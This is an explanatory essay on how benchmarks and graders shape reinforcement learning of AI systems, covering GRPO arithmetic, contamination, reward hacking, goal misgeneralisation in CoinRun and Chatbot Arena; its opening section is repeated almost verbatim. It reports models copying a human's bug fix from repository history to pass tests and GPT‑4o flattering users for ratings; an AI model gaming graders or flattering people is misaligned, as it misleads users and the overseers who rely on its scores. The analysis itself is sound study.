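# How benchmarks and fixed evaluation targets shape what reinforcement learning optimises

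## How a benchmark becomes a training target

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, the much broader first stage in which a model learns to predict text. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving an equation or fixing code. A grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to increase it.

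A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. In principle, it is separate from training, but developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at and can choose what to train on with that in mind. How much this matters depends on what a model learns when it is trained towards a score, which is easiest to see in a single training step.

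### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models. Each training step covers 32 questions. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A rule-based grader scores every attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics, or by running the code against prepared tests in programming. A second rule gives some reward for using the required format. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 such steps. When a program can check the results like this, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

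"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same question. The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The usual method before it trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would turn out, and used that prediction as the baseline. GRPO drops the second model and takes the group's own average as the baseline. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

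advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every word in the attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Their exact size depends on the formula used for the standard deviation, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) lists among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared distances shrinks the advantages to about ±0.87 but doesn't change their signs.

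Now suppose all four attempts pass. The mean reward is 1 and every attempt matches it, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) The model learns nothing from this question, and it would learn nothing from four failures either. *DAPO* (2025) found that the number of questions with only correct attempts kept rising during training, so it discarded uniform groups and drew new questions until the batch was full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this narrows training to problems of middling difficulty. The arithmetic supports this objection, because with 16 attempts per group, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in about 85% of groups, so most groups for problems at the edge of its ability are discarded.

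Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of strongly reinforcing rare successes. If one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which nearly all attempts get the same result. A rare success is reinforced equally whether the model found a real solution or stumbled on a flaw in the test.

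Nothing else about the attempt enters the calculation. An attempt that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out gets the same advantage as a sound derivation, and every word in it, errors included, becomes more likely. The full GRPO objective also limits how far a single step can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy, but neither part contains any information about the task. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the quality of the grader. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs.

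### The same parts

To run this step, a developer needs a task, a setting in which the model can act, and a grader. Researchers call the three together an environment, though usage varies. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, give the example of a code repository frozen when some of its tests fail. The model edits the code using an operating system and tools, and the grader reruns the tests. This description also fits SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of software repair. Whoever runs such a program can report the score in a results table or use it in the advantage formula to train the model.

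Prime Intellect, which hosts a public exchange for environments, says that environments and evaluations of agents are "basically the same thing". Both consist of a dataset, a harness (the code that connects the model to the task) and scoring rules. The company describes the roughly 365,000 tasks in its 2026 catalogue, more than half of them in software engineering, as ready for both evaluation and training.

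The two uses still put different demands on a task. A benchmark can work with a few hundred problems, including some that no model yet solves. Training needs far more problems, and the model has to succeed sometimes and fail sometimes. Training also uses the grader much more heavily. R1-Zero's graders scored roughly 5.3 million attempts, at 512 per step. A loophole that one attempt in ten thousand would find may never show up in a single run of the benchmark, but in a training run of that size the model will find it hundreds of times, and the formula will reinforce it each time.

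### Four routes into training

The most direct way for a benchmark to enter training is contamination, in which its items leak into the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that cheat on machine-learning tasks, reviews the known forms. Developers may train on the test data itself, a filter that looks for matching strings may miss a paraphrased item, or an item may arrive inside another dataset derived from the benchmark. A typical case would be a word problem from a test that appears on a homework site with the names changed. Careful developers search for such overlaps. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a search can find shared problems, but it would not flag a new problem written in the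 benchmark's format, which the usual rules allow.

A benchmark can also become a training target when developers build training environments that resemble it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December. He argued that benchmarks are almost by construction verifiable environments, so teams inevitably build training environments close to the small range of tasks that benchmarks cover. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he wrote. *DeepSeekMath* is an early example and describes the practice openly. Its reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and the resulting model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. The paper labels both benchmarks as in-domain, meaning from the same subject as the training tasks. The model also improved on the benchmarks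 that had no related questions in the reinforcement learning data.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried to measure how much this kind of preparation raises scores. They took 56 models that had only been pre-trained and split them at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer material into pre-training. For the same amount of computation, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and both leads shrank to half a point. They also compared older models with and without such training. Those with it scored 8.6 points higher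 on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original leads.

The same paper checks whether leaked test items could have produced the original gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead when the researchers scored them by the probability they assigned to each full answer. A lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice form. Practice with multiple-choice questions would explain why the format made such a difference, but memory of the questions would not.

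I would call this narrow targeting, if the term did not sound like an accusation.

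## How a benchmark becomes a training target

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, the much broader first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model attempts tasks, such as solving an equation or fixing broken code, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward.

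A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. In principle it is separate from training, but developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and they can choose what to train on with that in mind. How much this matters depends on what a model learns when it trains towards a score, which is easiest to see in a single training step.

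### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the training settings for its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In each step, the model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A rule-based grader scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics, or by running the code against prepared tests in programming. A second rule gives some reward for using the required format. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 such steps. When a program can check the results like this, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

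"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same question. The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The usual method before it trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would turn out, and used that prediction as the baseline. GRPO drops the second model and takes the group's own average as the baseline. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

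advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every word in the attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Their size depends on how the standard deviation is computed, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) lists among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared distances shrinks the advantages to about ±0.87 but doesn't change their signs.

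If all four attempts pass, the mean is 1, every difference from it is zero, and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from this question, and the same is true if all four attempts fail. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of questions with only correct attempts kept rising during training. It discards groups whose attempts all pass or all fail, and draws new questions until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this narrows training to problems of middling difficulty. The arithmetic supports the objection, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about 85% of groups, so it rarely learns from problems at the edge of its ability.

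Dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards questions on which nearly all attempts agree, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. A rare success therefore gets a strong update, which is the same size whether the model found a real solution or stumbled on a flaw in the test.

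The calculation uses nothing about an attempt except its grade. An attempt that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out gets the same advantage as a sound derivation, and every word in it, errors included, becomes more likely. The full GRPO objective also limits how far a single step can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy, but neither part contains any information about the task. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the grader. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs.

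### The same parts

To run this step, a developer needs a task, a setting in which the model can act, and a grader. Together these make up an environment, though usage of the word varies. In the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Barber and Denain give the example of a code repository frozen while some of its tests fail. The model edits the code using an operating system and tools, and the grader reruns the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of software repair, works in much the same way. Whoever runs such a program can report its score as a benchmark result or use it in the advantage formula to train the model.

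Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public exchange for environments, says that environments and evaluations of agents are "basically the same thing". Both consist of a dataset, a harness (the code that connects the model to the task) and scoring rules. In 2026 Prime Intellect offered about 365,000 tasks, more than half of them in software engineering, as ready for both evaluation and training.

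Benchmarks and training still need different things from a task. A benchmark can work with a few hundred problems, including some that no model yet solves. Training needs far more problems, and the model has to succeed sometimes and fail sometimes. It also requires much more grading. At 512 attempts a step, R1-Zero's graders scored roughly 5.3 million attempts. A loophole that one attempt in ten thousand would find may never show up in a single benchmark run. In a training run of that size, the model could find it hundreds of times, and training would usually reinforce it.

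### Four routes into training

A benchmark enters training most directly through contamination, when its items leak into the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that cheat on machine-learning tasks, reviews the known forms. Developers may include the test data itself, a paraphrased item may slip past a filter that looks for matching strings, or an item may arrive inside another dataset derived from the benchmark. A typical case would be a word problem from a test that turns up on a homework site with the names changed. Careful developers search for such overlaps. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a search can find a shared problem, but it would not flag a new problem in the benchmark's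 format, which the usual rules allow.

Developers can therefore build environments that resemble the benchmark without breaking any rule. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this second route in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December. He argued that benchmarks are almost by construction verifiable environments, so teams inevitably build training environments close to the narrow range of tasks that benchmarks cover. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he wrote. *DeepSeekMath* openly reports an early example. Its reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and the resulting model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. The paper labels both benchmarks as in-domain, meaning from the same subject as the training tasks. The model also improved on benchmarks that had no related questions in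 the reinforcement learning data.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried to measure how much such preparation raises scores. They took 56 models that had only been through pre-training and split them at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention practices such as mixing instruction data into pre-training. For the same amount of computation, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point after the researchers gave every model the same extra training, on roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models with this extra training also outscored older models without it by 8.6 and 22.3 points, similar to the newer models' original leads.

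The paper checks whether leaked test items could have produced the original gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead when the researchers took the full answer with the highest probability as each model's choice. A lead appeared when they rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice form. Practice with that form would explain the difference, but memory of the questions would not.

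This practice can reasonably be called narrow targeting, though the term does not imply cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and object only that it distorts comparisons between models. Practice at word problems does make a model better at them, so their results do not show that the newer models' skill was fake. But the advantage took little training to acquire, which makes it a poor guide to any deeper difference between the two generations. The experiment concerned pre-training and supervised examples, so it applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

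A third route needs no training task that resembles the benchmark. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and try many settings, and they may keep whichever scores best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Google and Meta chose the pre-training data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive trials of this sort. The risk is overfitting, where the choice reflects chance features of one particular test. Suppose ten checkpoints would each solve half of all problems of some kind, and a developer runs them on a benchmark of 500 such problems. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score 53.4% on average, despite being no better than the others. *BAITBENCH* describes the signal here as coming through the evaluator and bypassing the data,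 so a search of the training data will not reveal it.

Public rankings can also determine what a team works on. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to concentrate the company on improving ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal, citing reports by the Wall Street Journal and The Information. Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten ChatGPT on several benchmarks and third-party leaderboards. This fourth route is the least direct, and the example shows that it is hard to trace. In his memo, Altman asked for better personalisation, speed and reliability, none of which is the same as a higher score on the benchmarks where Gemini 3 had beaten ChatGPT.

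### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

All four routes are examples of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A score tracks ability as long as most ways of getting a high score require ability, but pressure to raise the score favours any method that works, including those that don't require ability. The law predicts the direction of this effect but not its size, and a test under pressure can keep much of its value.

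Goodhart's law also applies to measures that aren't benchmarks, such as user ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users press thumbs-up for agreeable answers as well as good ones, and the training made the model better at winning their approval. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports, citing people involved in the training, that early versions of GPT‑4o trained heavily on user preferences hardly improved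 on internal tests of science and reasoning.

Reward hacking is a different fault from contamination, overfitting or narrow targeting, because it happens inside a single attempt. The model gets a high reward without doing what the task's author intended. One researcher told Barber and Denain of the standard trap in software repair: if the repository still contains its later history, the model can look up the commit in which a human fixed the bug and copy the fix. The tests pass, the reward is 1, and the whole attempt, lookup included, becomes more likely next time. This can happen in an environment that resembles no benchmark. (Whether a model that trains on many such graders acquires a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, known as reward seeking, is a further question.)

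The distinctions matter because different checks expose each fault. A fresh set of problems of the same kind will usually lower a score that came from leaked items or from picking the luckiest checkpoint. It won't lower a score that came from narrow targeting, because the model can do problems of that kind, and only a different kind of task will reveal the limit. Reward hacking can go undetected on any number of new tasks if the grader keeps the same flaw, so someone has to read the attempts. Readers can't tell these causes apart if they have only a published score. *AI in 2025*, a review essay, called that year's apparent progress an unknown mixture of real capability, hidden contamination and "benchmaxxing", the slang for drilling a model on a small set of fixed examples.

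### Do researchers aim at the tests?

Ilya Sutskever thinks AI developers turn benchmarks into training targets, mostly without meaning to. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, he discussed why models did so well on difficult evaluations yet had so little economic effect. His example was a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

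Sutskever offered two explanations. The one he called more whimsical was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other was that researchers didn't have to choose the data for pre-training, because they used everything, but they do have to choose which environments to build for reinforcement learning. Researchers who want good results at launch will "take inspiration from the evals". If the models also generalise poorly, their high scores reflect little ability beyond the evals. Sutskever compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever replied that the models are even more like the first student.

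Training models to do well on tests does much harm only if they generalise poorly. If they generalised well, a model trained for programming contests would become a good programmer anyway. Patel concluded that developers can either keep widening the range of environments or find a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve elsewhere.

This is only an informed opinion. Sutskever knows the field well, but he introduced the point about environment teams with "From what I hear" and said of the rest that it "could explain a lot". He cited no cases or measurements. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the interview, questions why benchmark scores should be expected to have anything to do with usefulness. If they don't, the sensible response is to look for better measurements. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the scores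 rose so much, which Sutskever was trying to do.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier labs and newer AI companies, half in calls and half in writing. According to these interviews, labs build environments themselves and also buy them, often on contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as shared ones. One firm estimates that a lab then spends about $2,400 on computation for each task in training, so a bad task can waste more money than its purchase price.

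The interviewees put resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment. A high reward has to mean that the model solved the task, and an environment needs many rounds of repair before that holds. Difficulty came next, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 73% of the time. One interviewee suggested retiring a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time.

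The interviews only partly fit Sutskever's account of what the labs want to train. Benchmarks do serve as templates for training environments. SWE-bench-style tasks were a starting point for coding environments, Prime Intellect has paid bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks, and one interviewee thought the best task builders were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". But demand was shifting towards office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records. Demand for mathematics seemed to be shrinking, partly because it transfers less well to other abilities. One founder said that labs strongly favour work that is both valuable and quantifiable. That is a preference for work a grader can score, which is a broader category than published tests. Nobody in the published account describes a lab ordering environments to raise a particular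 benchmark score.

That silence is weak evidence. Many of the interviewees sell environments, and sellers often do not know what happens to their product after delivery. One founder said it would be hard to tell even how much customers use it for reinforcement learning. The labs have also been moving more of the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

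## Arcade games: fixed game suites and generated levels

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets a program play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 home console. The agent receives the screen image, chooses joystick moves and earns the game's points as its reward. Reinforcement learning researchers openly trained agents on the same games they used to score them. Hundreds of papers used the platform, and DQN, a neural-network agent from 2015, was the first to play a large fraction of the games at a human level.

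The platform's designers wanted to measure general competence, so they used five games for tuning algorithms' settings and kept the others for testing. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that later researchers applied this split inconsistently. Some tuned on the whole suite, and others tuned separately for each game. Even a careful split tested only whether the settings worked on new games, because each agent was still trained and tested on the same game.

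### Memorised moves

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so each game began in the same state and the same moves always led to the same result. An agent could therefore do well by finding one good sequence of moves and repeating it without reacting to the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It stores the sequences of moves it has tried in a tree, along with the points they earned, then replays the best one so far, occasionally making a random move to find a better one. It learns nothing about what the picture means. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN, and 1,432 in Space Invaders, compared with 673 for DQN. DQN won the other three games in this comparison, but in an earlier one, under different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

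To expose such agents, Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions". At each time step the environment executes

- the agent's chosen action, with probability 1 − ς
- the previously executed action again, with probability ς

With ς set to 0.25, sticky actions give the environment a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. An agent that reacts to the screen can cope with a short delay, but a memorised sequence soon falls out of step. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on schedule is about 0.3%. The average score of the Brute, which memorises action sequences, fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's average went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. In 2018, the research framework *Dopamine* turned sticky actions on by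 default.

So DQN had evidently learned more than a list of moves. But sticky actions only disturb the timing of those moves. The layouts, enemies and starting positions stay the same, so an agent can respond well to every screen it knows and still play badly on a new one.

### Levels from a generator

Testing for that requires new levels, and the cheapest way to get them is to write a program that generates them. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game called CoinRun at OpenAI. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle or enemy. Only the coin earns a reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an effectively unlimited supply, for the same number of time steps. They then tested the agents on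 levels none of them had encountered. These are the percentages of levels solved by the larger of the two main networks they compared:

| Training levels | Solved, training levels | Solved, new levels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
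| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | none |

Solving two thirds of new levels, as in the first row, may be only modestly better than playing blind, because in a later version of CoinRun an agent trained with its view blanked out still earned half the maximum reward. The smaller network needed more levels, and with 4,000 its gap was still almost 12 points. Mazes were harder still, and the larger network, with a memory component added, had a gap of about 12 points after training on 16,000 of them. The gap disappeared only at 128,000.

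OpenAI followed this with Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels, including a revised CoinRun. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen ones. In many of the games, larger training sets eventually improved scores on the training levels too. The researchers attribute this to easier levels in the large sets, which prepare the agent for harder ones.

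The researchers also imitated Atari games by giving the agent a fixed sequence of levels. It always started on the same first level, moved to the same second level if it succeeded, and started over if it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. But tests with the levels in random order showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The researchers called sticky actions a superficial remedy because an Atari agent still encounters nearly identical situations when they are used.

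### The moved coin

The coin is at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, ten times the number that had closed the generalisation gap in Procgen. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

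The reward had been correct throughout, because the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that had learned to seek the coin would have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to go right. The researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike reward hacking, it does not involve exploiting a flaw in the reward.

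This agent still got the coin in many levels, since a character running right will often bump into it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. Without the baseline, a success rate near 60% could easily be mistaken for partial understanding.

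Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out which wrong goal the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward during training, predicted the most reward just before the wall. Training had apparently taught the part that chooses actions to move right, but had taught the critic to value the wall.

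When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters before making these changes. The agent that runs right would have scored excellently on any number of new levels from the original generator.

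### Generated goals

One response is to vary the goal as well as the level, as DeepMind did in XLand, a simulated 3D world described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). Each task consists of a landscape containing movable objects, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players. The generator combines simple relations into goals, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. It can produce more than 10³⁷ two-player games, and the agent trained on about 700,000 of them. The agent receives its goal as an input, so it cannot rely on a single habit like running right.

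A given agent would learn nothing from most of these tasks, because they are too easy or too hard for it at that moment. The training system therefore ran the agent ten times on each proposed task and compared its scores with those of a policy that acts at random. It kept a task only if the agent rarely scored high but usually beat the random policy, and the random policy scored badly. The thresholds for these criteria also changed during training, because DeepMind trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and periodically replaced a weaker agent with a modified copy of a stronger one. In an experiment without this adaptive selection, performance at the 10th percentile of tasks was about 65% lower.

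DeepMind held out 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven sets of other players, for a total of 11,746 test tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, though this is a low bar because reaching the goal for one instant of a two-minute episode counts. The researchers judged the remaining tasks impossible, and many of these required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

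The agent's limits were clearer on a further 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand. In one, the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the generator never produced. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, froze it in place and walked up. It had succeeded outside the training distribution, though throwing objects about may have been its general habit when stuck. It failed tasks that needed several ramps. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and stayed there. No training world had contained a pit without a way out, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that their agents assume they cannot get trapped.

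The agent also failed to lead another player onto a particular floor, although that player was programmed to follow it, because it didn't experiment with the other player's behaviour. After about 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of this task, it succeeded consistently. Agents starting from scratch usually learned nothing useful from the same extra training on a range of handwritten tasks. The broad training had therefore helped the agent learn even tasks it failed at first.

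### Puzzle generators for language models

Researchers have since applied the same approach to language models, using text puzzles instead of game levels. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 puzzle generators by hand, covering tasks such as sudoku, sorting a list and finding an antiderivative. They didn't let a model invent the tasks because it might produce incorrect problems or faulty graders. Each generator comes with a program that checks the answers, and the model can't run code to solve the puzzles. Training starts with the easiest problems, and the generator adds a harder level once the model correctly answers at least 90% of the hardest current ones. When difficulty was instead fixed at a low level, the model eventually solved every problem and stopped learning.

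The main experiment tested models on 50 puzzle types they had never trained on, with 50 problems from each. The researchers trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 other types. Each larger collection included the smaller ones, and the training set-up was otherwise the same. Accuracy on the unseen types rose with the number of training types for all four models. A single generator can supply unlimited problems, so the benefit came from the additional types. CoinRun agents similarly needed to train on many levels before they could handle new ones.

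One weakness is that the reserved types are a random sample from the same collection. The same people wrote them on the same principles, and some may closely resemble training types. Results on established benchmarks are therefore more persuasive. Training on all 400 types raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 3.37 percentage points across six tests of mathematics, programming and logic. Continuing the model's original training added only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computation. That comparison favours the puzzles, because the model had already learned most of what it could from its original data. In a fairer comparison, another small model was trained on either the puzzles or about 103,000 mathematics problems that were new to it, and it scored about 2 points higher with the puzzles.

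Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated training and test games more strictly in *Witness* and got more modest results. They trained models on 22 games in which the player draws a path across a grid under a hidden rule and has to infer the rule from rejected attempts. They then tested the models on 17 games whose rules were not used in training. The score compares the number of moves with a human's and is zero for an unsolved level. Training raised the score of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B from 2.1 to 5.4 and the number of levels it solved from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. A 9-billion-parameter model did not improve even on the training games.

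It is also unclear whether the larger model got better at discovering rules. Before training, it scored 8.0 on a separate set of games, and telling it the rules raised that only to 10.1, so a large part of its difficulty was in applying rules it already had. Training may have helped mostly with applying rules. But the model's average score on four outside tests of rule inference and hypothesis testing rose by 4.1 points, which suggests that Ning and colleagues' training also improved rule discovery at least somewhat.

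The benefit of variety therefore depends on what the generator varies. New layouts make a memorised route useless, and new puzzle types make a trick for one puzzle less valuable. The model can still rely on anything that stays constant across all the tasks, such as the position of a coin or the fact that every pit has an exit. A test set from the same generator shares those constants, so a small gap between training and test scores is no evidence that the model can do without them. Testing whether it can requires a task that changes one of the constants, and so far people have mostly had to think of those tasks themselves.

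## Chatbot Arena: training for a public vote

On Chatbot Arena, members of the public decide what counts as success, a job done by a program in the games and puzzles. A visitor types any question or request and gets two answers side by side from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue for as many turns as they like, then picks the better model, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The platform chooses the pair, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so visitors can't vote for a model because of its reputation.

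LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By April 2025 it had collected about 3 million votes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. Developers can learn what voters like, even though they can't memorise the questions in advance because the questions change every day.

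### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. The Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. On the Arena's scale, and leaving ties aside, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. If A is 100 points above B, it should win 64% of their battles. If B is also 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared them.

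Every score has a sampling error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error for a model facing equally strong opponents as about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and halving it takes four times as many votes.

The method also assumes stable conditions, but conditions on the Arena change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose battles gradually shifted from one type of task to another, and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four. On the Arena itself, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, though the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list of retired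 models from June 2025.

### The best of 27

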